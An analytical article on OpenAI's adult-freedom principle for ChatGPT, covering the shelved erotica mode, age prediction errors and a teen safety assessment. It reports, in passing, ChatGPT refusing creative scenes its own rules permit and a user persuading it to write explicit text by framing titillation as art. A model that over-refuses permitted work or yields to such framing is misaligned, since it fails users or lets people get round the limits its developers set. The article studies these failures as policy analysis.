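# OpenAI's "treat adult users like adults" principle and the tradeoff between freedom and safety

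## What OpenAI said in September 2025, and the argument for adult freedom

"Treat our adult users like adults" is a principle OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses to decide what the chatbot may write and for whom. The company wants to give adults as much freedom as it can without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the principle publicly in a post on 16 September 2025, in which he also promised stricter limits for teenagers. It applies to flirtation, dark fiction and erotica, and to how ChatGPT should treat an adult in a mental-health crisis.

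ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. This training lets it answer questions, draft letters or play a character, but does not determine which requests it should refuse. OpenAI sets those limits through further training, and through monitoring and other controls in the product. It describes the behaviour it wants in the Model Spec, a public document first issued in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the contents into hard rules, which no user or developer can lift, and defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. For example, a hard rule requires the model to refuse to help build a bomb, but politeness is only a default, so the model should generally roast a user who asks for it. OpenAI concedes that its models do not always behave as the document describes.

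To apply different rules to adults and teenagers, OpenAI needs a way to tell them apart. Age prediction software estimates whether a user is under 18 from the account's behaviour and details. In age verification, users prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, which a company called Persona checks for OpenAI. Users whom OpenAI knows or believes to be minors get a restricted version of ChatGPT, the under-18 experience, which has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026.

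### The post of 16 September 2025

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, set out principles on privacy, freedom and teen safety, and admitted that they conflict. He argued that people confide in ChatGPT much as they do in a doctor or a lawyer, and that society should protect those conversations to the same degree. But automated systems would still watch for serious misuse, and people might review the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life. He wanted users to be free to use OpenAI's tools as they like "within very broad bounds of safety", but for teenagers he put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. He published the post the month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company.

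Altman explicitly ranked safety, freedom and privacy only for teenagers. For adults, safety limits freedom, and privacy has two exceptions: when monitoring finds a grave threat, and when OpenAI wants to know someone's age. Altman called asking for identity documents a privacy compromise for adults, but a worthwhile one. Adults would therefore give up some privacy in exchange for their own freedom and the safety of other people's children.

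Altman's two examples were flirtatious talk and suicide, which he called much more difficult. ChatGPT does not flirt much by default. It should do so if an adult asks, but not if a 15-year-old does. By default it should not give anyone instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a short story in which a character takes his own life. It should not help a 15-year-old write the same story for a school class, because Altman ruled out discussing suicide with teenagers even in creative writing. If a 15-year-old has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach his parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities where harm was imminent. Altman did not describe contacting the authorities about an adult.

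The teenage writer loses something valuable here, and Altman accepted that loss. Three months later, OpenAI turned the policy into written Under-18 Principles. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it promised to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them or treating them as adults.

### How the rules on adult content changed

OpenAI had been moving towards this position for more than a year. In the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, it told its models not to produce "not safe for work" content, meaning anything out of place in a professional conversation, such as erotica, extreme gore and slurs. Elizabeth Nolan Brown of Reason magazine noted that the company was also exploring whether it could responsibly offer such material. GZERO Media cited an example from the document in which the model was supposed to decline a user's request for a steamy story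 about two people having sex on a train.

In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around what it called intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) defined this as the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, so long as the model does no significant harm to the user or others. The blogger thezvi summarised the resulting tiers in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Sexual content involving minors stayed off limits in every form. The model could rework user-supplied text containing hazardous information or sensitive personal data. Erotica and gore became "sensitive" content, acceptable in some contexts. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models keep to such documents, reproduces the wording, which rules out erotica and extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where it is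 appropriate. In that version the good and bad answers both include the opening line of the train story, but differ in whether the story becomes explicit.

The word "creative" is broad, and people complained about it from both sides. A user whom thezvi quoted got explicit text by persuading ChatGPT that purely titillating writing can count as art. A novelist complained in the forum post *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* that ChatGPT refused scenes the published rule permits. Other users wanted a setting they could switch on, instead of having ChatGPT judge what counts as art. The Decoder reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was planning a "grown-up mode", which Altman had hinted at earlier. In *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, a petition on the company's forum, a user proposed that ChatGPT ask for confirmation and then write whatever an adult wanted, as long as it was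 private, fictional and legal.

Altman seemed to grant the wish on 14 October 2025, when he announced erotica for verified adults, as Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported. In September 2026 the planned setting, adult mode, still had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The written rule has probably not changed either. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. It mentions no change to the rule on erotica, though each revision also included smaller edits that it did not itemise.

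Erotica was a harder test of the adult-freedom principle than flirtation. Users could change the default on flirtation by asking, but they could not override the limit on erotica, so OpenAI could apply the principle to erotica only by rewriting that rule.

### The argument for adult freedom

Altman never laid his reasoning out step by step. Pieced together from the September post and from two posts on the social network X on 14 and 15 October 2025, it goes roughly like this:

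1. Adults may judge their own good, as long as they do not harm others.
2. Limits that protect a few people burden the many who do not need them.
3. A company has no authority to police the morals of adults.
4. OpenAI can separate the people who need protection from everyone else.

It follows that OpenAI should keep the limits for people who need protection and lift them for everyone else.

John Stuart Mill made a similar claim about adult judgment in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others; "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill exempted children and people who still need others to take care of them. OpenAI's version is less definite about whose harm counts. In February 2025 the company treated significant harm to the user as a reason to refuse. In September Altman wrote of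 freedom "without causing harm", which could mean harm to anyone, but in October he wrote of things that "cause harm to others". If harm to the user counts, OpenAI has kept the right to judge what is good for an adult, and the remaining question is how often it will use that right.

The argument doesn't justify giving adults more freedom when other people are at risk, and OpenAI has acted accordingly. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks in October 2026, in some respects regardless of the user's age.

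To show that restrictions burden many users, Altman cited OpenAI's own experience. In a 14 October post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. The forum petition calls the limits infantilising and adds that they fall hardest on lonely, unconventional or disabled people who rely on AI for support. That point is fair, but it also supports the case for limits, because lonely people who rely on a chatbot for support are among those whom a critic would most want to protect.

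The next day Altman wrote in a post that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He argued that society already draws boundaries of this kind, as with R-rated films, which under-17s in American cinemas may see only with a parent or guardian. OpenAI explained its position more fully in March 2026. It wrote that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale.

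This is a good reason for modesty, but it settles less than it seems to. OpenAI makes moral judgments whatever it does. Its rule on erotica, for example, also covers depictions of non-consensual sex. Nobody elected the company to restrict adults or to decide how much risk to take with their health.

Altman made one exception among adults: OpenAI would treat users in a mental-health crisis "very different" from others. He also said it would try, "without being paternalistic", to help users achieve their long-term goals. The idea seems to be that a person in crisis has aims he would endorse when calmer, and that serving those aims respects his judgment. But ChatGPT has to work out what those aims are during the conversation.

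### Refusal and coercion

Mill was writing about power that society uses against a person's will, and a company that declines to write an erotic story does not use that kind of power. If a bookshop does not sell the book a reader wants, he can go to another shop, and nobody thinks the first one has violated his liberty. On this view, the appeal to autonomy is misplaced because an adult's right to judge his own good does not include a right to OpenAI's help.

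OpenAI's best reply is that it expects AI to become a foundational technology, comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and so says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary. This argument has some force for information and political debate, where a dominant chatbot's refusals could narrow what a whole society reads. It has much less for erotica, which is easy to find elsewhere. It also raises the question of who should set the rules, since the public usually has a say in how infrastructure is governed, but OpenAI writes these rules itself.

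Another reply doesn't depend on coercion. Refusing an adult who could go elsewhere can still be disrespectful if the company refuses because it thinks he can't be trusted with what he asked for. That seems right, but the objection applies only to that reason for refusing. OpenAI could avoid it by declining to write erotica simply because it doesn't want to be in that business.

People on both sides doubt the stated reasons. In an interview for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one user of AI companions dismissed the industry's concern for such users as "benevolent paternalism" that covered for cutting costs. Futurism suspected the opposite, that Altman wanted maximum freedom to provide what users want with as little responsibility as possible. Either suspicion could be true of OpenAI without strengthening or weakening the argument for adult freedom.

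### A film does not answer back

The comparison with films has another difficulty. A ratings board watches a finished film, cinema staff check ages at the door, and everyone inside sees the same two hours. ChatGPT writes each line in answer to the person typing, and the exchange can go on for months. Emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace human relationships or harm the user's wellbeing, may therefore be a greater danger than any one scene. Newsio's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t ‘moral police of the world’* (2025) carried a statement from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, warning of harms from "synthetic intimacy". Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The survey came from a counselling firm and the figure may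 well be too high, but even a tenth of it would mean millions of people.

A defender of Altman can answer that responsiveness also helps, because a chatbot, unlike a film, can sometimes detect a user's distress and adjust its replies. OpenAI can also act against reliance without banning any subject. On 27 October 2025 it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance. It gave the section the highest level of authority, which means OpenAI does not let users switch it off.

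That is a reasonable answer, but it gives up part of the principle. An adult cannot have a chatbot that will deepen his dependence on it, even if he clearly asks for one. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had promised a ChatGPT that would act like a friend and be very "human-like" for anyone who wanted that.

Under OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took this as an admission that the company can turn harmful features off but chooses to leave them on for adults. That doesn't quite follow, because a rule can suit a 15-year-old but unduly restrict a 40-year-old, as with alcohol. But if a feature does harm adults, their age alone does not justify leaving it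 on. Altman's comparison works well for a scene that ChatGPT writes for a novelist but poorly for a companion that someone talks to every night.

### Telling people apart

The argument so far assumes that OpenAI can separate the people it wants to free from the people it wants to protect. If it cannot, whatever rule it picks will apply to a group of mostly healthy adults that also includes some 15-year-olds and some people in crisis. Respect for adult judgment is not enough to settle what that rule should be. OpenAI would have to weigh many small losses, such as a romance writer's refused scene, against a few very grave ones, and could easily conclude that restriction is better. The argument for adult freedom therefore depends on whether OpenAI's software and procedures can separate these groups, which can be tested against evidence.

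OpenAI has to sort people by age and by state of mind. On age, it can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The company told Fortune (2025) that it defaults to the under-18 experience when it cannot confidently confirm a user's age, and that adults can prove theirs to correct a mistake. This default lets fewer minors through as adults but restricts more adults. It does not help when the software confidently judges a 15-year-old to be 30. The investor Mark Cuban did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough". He also worried about psychological damage to young adults, whom even a perfect age check would let through.

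State of mind is harder to verify than age. A document can establish for good that someone is an adult, but no document shows that a person is well, and someone who is well can become unwell within days, perhaps without realising it. Altman's own example shows the problem. A novelist who wants a story about suicide can send ChatGPT the same words as a man in danger who has learned to present his questions as fiction, and age verification would pass them both.

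The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* pointed out that Altman had not explained how OpenAI would identify users in crisis. He also had not said what it would do when unsure. His rule for uncertainty about age was to play it safe. Applying the same rule to state of mind would mean restricting adults at every ambiguous sign of distress, which would bring back much of the caution he was promising to relax.

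## The plan to allow erotica, and why it was shelved

Altman's post of 14 October 2025 was mostly about loosening ChatGPT in general. He wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax most restrictions. A new version would bring back what people had liked about GPT-4o, a more personable model that OpenAI had replaced in August and restored after protests. In December, as age checks spread, the company would also allow "erotica for verified adults". In a separate post, quoted in PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025), he added that users would not get it unless they asked.

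Altman was therefore offering adults both explicit writing and a friendlier companion, which carry different risks. In *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, Nolan (2025) described users who mourned GPT-4o as a lost friend or lover, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it. A novelist who wants help with a love scene is not seeking that kind of attachment. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, complained that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romance, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. She worried more about romance because it could leave users vulnerable to the company behind the chatbot.

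Altman had not planned to make the promise, and it caught OpenAI's press team unprepared, according to several people cited in Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025). Hours earlier, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) had introduced a council of eight outside researchers and experts to advise the company and help define healthy use of AI for all ages. Altman announced the plan to allow erotica before the council could advise on it as a body.

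### The public reaction

Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would "backfire. Hard". Roytburg (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica* that Cuban expected parents to distrust the age checks and steer their children to other chatbots. He said he was less concerned about pornography than about children forming relationships with a chatbot without their parents knowing. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose bill on children's use of companion chatbots the governor had just vetoed, said in a press release from her office (2025) that AI companies would always put profits before children's lives. A reliable age check would answer much of this criticism.

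The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) wanted OpenAI to drop the plan even for adults. NCOSE (2025) called sexualised chatbots "data-harvesting tools" built to keep users engaged. As evidence of harm, it cited an August 2025 study in which adults who used romantic or sexual AI, especially young men, reported more depression and less satisfaction with life (Crossmap, *Erotica's addition to ChatGPT draws concerns over mental health risks*). The finding is a reason to worry but a weak basis for a ban, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek out such chatbots.

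Some adults had ordinary uses in mind. AI Apps for Authors, a website for writers, compared ChatGPT to a critique partner who covers their eyes whenever a scene turns intimate. Its writer wanted help planning such scenes and improving stale dialogue, and didn't need pictures. Semafor's reporter thought critics misunderstood the audience. At one erotic chatbot service the reporter had looked into, many users, perhaps most, were women.

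Supporters could also point out that erotica is generally lawful for adults and that other companies already sold it through chatbots. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had given its chatbot Grok a sexualised anime character called Ani. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) cited an estimate of 29 million active users of chatbots made specifically for romantic or sexual bonding. If OpenAI stays out, these people will use other products, some from companies with fewer safeguards. Tracey Follows, a futurist quoted in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), expected smaller, less corporate firms to take over the market that large ones were leaving.

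This argument is good for adults who are already looking for an erotic chatbot, but weaker for everyone else, because a careful company can still do more harm than a careless one if it reaches far more people. People have to seek out a companion app, but ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in March 2026, most of whom presumably came for something else. About 100 million of them were minors, by the Wall Street Journal's figures.

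### Delays and a narrower design

OpenAI missed its December date. On 11 December Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that she expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026* (Peters, 2025) reported that OpenAI wanted to improve its age prediction first. In early March the company postponed the launch again, this time to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. It gave no new date but said adult mode was still coming.

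In mid-March the Wall Street Journal published a long account of the project, based partly on unnamed insiders. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* explained that adults could have explicit text conversations, but ChatGPT would not produce erotic images, voice or video. OpenAI also meant to block non-consensual scenes and any sexual content involving minors, though the Journal found that the company was struggling to do so reliably. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”* reported that a spokeswoman called the result "smut rather than pornography" and promised that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world.

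OpenAI had once considered allowing images as well as text. In May 2024 Joanne Jang, who helped write the first Model Spec, told NPR that the company wanted to discuss whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images, but she ruled out deepfakes, meaning fabricated pictures of real people (Michigan Public, 2024). Leaving out images was a sensible way to keep that promise. Grok's users had been using it to undress people in photographs, which a text-only mode cannot do. But the limit does not address emotional attachment, which can grow through text alone.

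On 26 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, and the company confirmed that the plan was on hold. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report published by The Star, gave the project's internal name as "Citron mode". OpenAI does not seem to have revived the project since, and there was no sign of a launch date by early December.

### Objections from advisers, staff, engineers and investors

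OpenAI briefed the Expert Council on adult mode in January 2026. According to the Journal, all eight members warned that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access to it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported that the company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

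The worry about minors was well founded, since OpenAI's age prediction had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Better software could in principle reduce that risk, but verified adults can also become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI had partly addressed this in its Model Spec, which already instructed ChatGPT not to foster reliance, but it is hard to see how a chatbot could play a user's lover every night and follow that rule. The council was predicting the effects of a product that nobody had used yet, so it could have been wrong. Still, OpenAI had chosen these experts, and none of them supported the plan.

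Employees raised some of the same concerns. The Journal reported that they feared compulsive use, a drift towards more and more extreme material, and chatbots replacing real-life social and romantic relationships. The Financial Times reported that some also asked whether an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making AI that benefits humanity. A defender of adult freedom would call most of these concerns paternalistic, because they are about what adults do to themselves, but that reply is less convincing for users who want to stop and cannot than for those who just like extreme stories.

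Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president in charge of product policy, the team that writes the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. The Journal reported that she had told colleagues she opposed adult mode, and that OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence. OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male employee. In the Journal's report, as quoted by Futurism, Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Nothing public settles the dispute, so her firing is poor evidence of how OpenAI treated dissent over erotica.

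OpenAI's engineers also ran into technical problems, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and getting them to write it reliably was harder than expected. When the engineers trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts, including bestiality and incest, which the engineers had difficulty filtering out.

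Even a perfect age check would not fix this problem, because the fault lies in what the model writes. Appealing to adult choice does not help much either, because an adult who asks for a love scene and gets bestiality did not choose that. And if a filter lets incest through, OpenAI has little reason to trust it to block sexual scenes involving minors, which the Model Spec forbids in every context.

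Some investors objected on commercial grounds. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that these investors saw a "relatively small upside" and did not understand why OpenAI would risk its reputation for it. Axios reported that the Grok scandal had frightened investors. Grok had generated sexual images of children, and even after xAI issued a fix, users could still make sexualised images of people who had not consented. OpenAI's text-only plan would not have allowed either kind of image, but investors were judging how a scandal would look, and a transcript of ChatGPT writing erotica for a 14-year-old would have looked terrible.

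### Whether revenue was the motive

Many critics thought OpenAI wanted to allow erotica to make money. Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford University's China Policy Lab who produced the estimate of 29 million users, told O'Brien that ChatGPT earned little from subscriptions and that erotic content would bring in "quick money". Roytburg cited a Deutsche Bank finding that demand for subscriptions in Europe had stopped growing.

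Altman had given the critics their best evidence. In a podcast in August 2025, he said OpenAI could do things to "juice growth or revenue" that would conflict with its long-term goals. Asked for an example of something it had resisted, he said it had not yet put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later, he promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica. The Journal also reported that he had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

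Altman did not strictly contradict himself, because an avatar is more than a text setting. OpenAI had also been considering erotica since at least May 2024, when Jang argued for giving people as much control as the law and other people's rights allow. It was also uncertain whether erotica would make money. Civitai, a start-up that hosts AI-generated art, allowed sexual images from the beginning and became a hub for fake pornography of celebrities. Under pressure from card processors and a new federal law, it banned deepfakes of real people, and engagement fell.

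Revenue was probably one motive among several. In October 2025 OpenAI's principle and its apparent commercial interest both favoured a launch, so we can't tell from the announcement which mattered more. By March 2026 the commercial case had changed. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) described OpenAI as concentrating on business customers and preparing to go public. In the same week it closed Sora, its video app, and had also scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, saw the end of adult mode as primarily "a pure business decision".

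Hurwitz is probably right about the timing. OpenAI carried on after the council objected in January, but stopped within weeks of deciding to drop its side projects. The safety objections may still have mattered a great deal, because they helped make the product a bad investment. The episode suggests that OpenAI will not defend adult freedom when doing so would significantly hurt its business.

### Waiting for research

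OpenAI gave a different reason, telling the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the company also cited a lack of hard data. Earlier in March, OpenAI had told the Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right. OpenAI has therefore postponed applying the principle to erotica without renouncing it.

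In October, OpenAI planned to give adults this freedom unless it had a good reason to withhold it. The postponement in March reversed that default, and OpenAI now withholds the freedom until research justifies granting it. That is defensible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, because dependence may take years to show and a company cannot easily take a companion away from people who rely on it, as OpenAI had already learned from the protests over GPT-4o. But OpenAI could have reasoned the same way in October, when Altman announced that the serious mental-health problems were under control.

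Press accounts of the delay mention no deadline and no finding that would be enough for OpenAI to go ahead, and a spokesperson told AFP there was "nothing further to add". Data on new uses of a chatbot will always be incomplete, so a company that wanted to avoid the subject could keep waiting indefinitely.

OpenAI could learn more without launching adult mode. Millions of adults already use romantic and erotic chatbots, and researchers could follow them over time to see whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people become heavy users. They could also test Askell's distinction by studying whether the harm comes mainly from romance. If it does, ChatGPT could write an explicit scene for a novelist and still decline to act as a user's romantic partner. Neither proof of age nor the planned limits on images and forbidden subjects would separate these uses, so ChatGPT would have to judge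 what each adult is using it for.

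## How ChatGPT tells adults from minors, and how often it fails

OpenAI shelved adult mode but still uses age prediction to decide who gets the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT. It began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presented it as a protection for teenagers that would also let the company treat adults like adults.

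### From a stated age to a selfie

OpenAI first relies on the age a user gives when signing up. It puts anyone who claims to be between 13 and 17 into the under-18 experience, and its terms bar younger children. A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 gets past this step, so OpenAI also runs a statistical model on accounts. The model combines the stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. Any of these signals can mislead. Algebra questions at four in the afternoon suggest a schoolchild, but they could also come from a parent helping with homework.

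The model uses these signals to estimate whether the user is under 18. In January OpenAI repeated its promise to default to the under-18 experience when in doubt, though that promise does not appear on the current help page. Estimates can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for a year may be moved to the teen version. His account stays open, and OpenAI sends him an email and a prompt to verify his age.

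Persona handles the age check, asking for a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. In January the company wrote that adults whom the software treats as minors would "always" have a fast and simple way to verify their age. But according to the current help page, adults whom a new estimate has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, while whether others can depends on the account.

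A user flagged as a minor can still study, write and ask questions. In principle, they see less graphic violence, fewer depictions of self-harm and no sexual, romantic or violent role play. ChatGPT might therefore refuse to act out a battle in a fantasy game for a 40-year-old flagged by mistake. ChatGPT for Teens, which replaced the earlier restricted version on 18 August 2026, adds break reminders and steers homework requests towards guided study. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours, and OpenAI alerts them in some high-risk situations.

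### The reported error rate

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's age-prediction system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which is still the only public figure for this error. Engadget described it as the rate "at one point", so it may not be the current rate. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gave the same figure without that qualification. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. It had already warned in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle.

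That reply is true but not very informative, since error rates can be high across a whole industry. OpenAI does not seem to have published its own rate for missed minors or misflagged adults. It is also unclear which minors the 12% refers to. The software only needs to detect teenagers who lie about their age, so the rate for that group is the one that matters. If OpenAI's test group also included teenagers who gave their real age, the software probably missed more than 12% of those who lied.

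### A worked example

Models of this kind usually produce a probability, and the company chooses the cut-off above which it treats an account as a minor's. A lower cut-off catches more minors but also more adults. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 900 million adults, which is close to its reported audience, and, for simplicity, that the software classifies all of them. The table compares two cut-offs. Only the 12% rate is reported, and the other three are assumptions.

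| Cut-off | Minors missed | Adults misflagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: misses 12% of minors, misflags 5% of adults (assumed) | 12 million | 45 million | 34% |
| Stricter: misses 4% of minors (assumed), misflags 15% of adults (assumed) | 4 million | 135 million | 58% |

With the looser cut-off, the software correctly flags 88 million minors and wrongly flags 45 million adults, so a third of the people in the teen version are adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces many mistakes. The stricter cut-off protects 8 million more minors but restricts 90 million more adults, or about 11 for each additional minor.

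That could still be a good trade. Many of those adults only want help with emails and would never notice, and the rest can usually fix the mistake with a selfie. A 13-year-old the system misses has no such remedy and may not want one. Since Altman ranks safety above freedom and privacy for teenagers, he should favour a fairly strict cut-off. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer a looser one. It shows no advertisements to flagged accounts, so it can lose revenue as well as goodwill when it misflags adults.

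The true number of missed minors is probably lower than in the example, because many teenagers state their real age. But whatever the exact numbers, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. OpenAI can reduce both only with a better model or better evidence of age.

### Testers who said they were 13

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families. In August and September, its testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they entered about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned locker combinations, summer camps, puberty and needing rides from their parents, and some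 told ChatGPT outright that they were 13.

No account moved to the teen version, and ChatGPT never asked a tester for proof of age. Yet its replies reflected what the testers had told it, and some correctly repeated that the user was 13. The language model had the information, but the system that sets protections did not act on it. OpenAI may have reasons for not relying on single statements, since an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story or as a joke. But it could at least ask for proof when a user repeatedly claims to be in middle school.

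The result is also hard to reconcile with the default OpenAI promised in January. An account with a week of history, an adult birth date and a user who talks like a 13-year-old seems a clear case of incomplete information. Either the model assigned a high probability to these users being adults, or OpenAI applies the default less broadly than it implied in its announcement.

The test cannot show how often age prediction fails. It covered only a few accounts, apparently new ones, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the people typing were imitating children. Because the model uses account age and long-term patterns, it might have flagged them as minors after a month, but a week is a long time for a 13-year-old to talk to the adult version. The institute did not test how often the software misflags adults. OpenAI reviewed a draft before publication, and the institute printed its comment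 on parental alerts, but the assessment includes no reply about age prediction. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which the institute wrote in August, lists as unknown how well OpenAI detects minors who use ChatGPT without logging in.

### How much the teen version protects

Identifying minors helps only to the extent that the restricted version of ChatGPT protects them. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the August launch, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The limits on sexual content mostly held. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual and romantic role play, but it answered as if it were the tester's partner when asked, "Are you cheating on me?"

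It did worse with teenagers in crisis. On 201 prompts that psychiatrists had identified as calling for professional help or a crisis line, ChatGPT named a crisis line in 33% of its answers before the launch and 23% afterwards, though it more often encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult (94%, up from 87%). The institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the decline.

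Parental alerts were also unreliable. Testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. OpenAI responded that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute stood by its interpretation and said some of the accounts had been linked for longer. It did receive four alerts during several weeks of heavier testing on two other accounts.

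OpenAI's own results are more favourable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model beat its predecessor in all six categories of its under-18 tests, including self-harm and sexual content. But OpenAI ran those tests with the teen protections already on, so they don't measure whether ChatGPT recognises a minor. The company also warned that scores on such difficult cases do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

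The institute also detected no difference between the answers given to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. OpenAI promised to treat teens like teens, but a single category for everyone from 13 to 17 is crude. It also makes errors near 18 more serious, because a 17-year-old gets the same version as a 13-year-old, while an 18-year-old gets the full adult version.

### Proof of age for erotica

The error rate would matter much less for erotica if OpenAI offered it only to people who had proved their age. In the worked example, the 12 million missed minors would still get ordinary adult answers, but they would also have to fool Persona before ChatGPT wrote anything explicit. Engadget calculated that a 12% error rate would have let millions of minors into erotic chats, which assumes that OpenAI would have accepted its own age estimate as sufficient. Altman's promise of erotica for "verified adults"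 suggests a stricter rule. But OpenAI delayed the launch partly to improve age prediction, so the estimate would presumably have played some role in deciding who got access.

Requiring proof of age also has weaknesses. A selfie without a document only gives Persona another estimate, based on a face instead of habits, and Persona cannot tell from a face whether someone turned 18 last month or will next month. An identity document establishes the date of birth, but a teenager can still use a tablet on which a verified parent is logged in. Requiring proof for erotica would also do nothing to keep minors from flirtation or dark fiction if OpenAI continued to allow those based on an estimate.

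Requiring proof of age for erotica would also change who has to give up privacy. Under age prediction, only adults whom the software misjudges have to show their faces. Under this rule, every adult who wanted erotica would have to. If a tenth of the 900 million adults wanted it (again an assumption), 90 million people would have to verify their age, twice as many as the looser cut-off misflags. They would at least gain access to something they had asked for, whereas misflagged adults have to verify just to regain access they already had.

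### The privacy cost

According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users may cover their identity numbers before uploading a document, but their name, photograph and date of birth must be visible.

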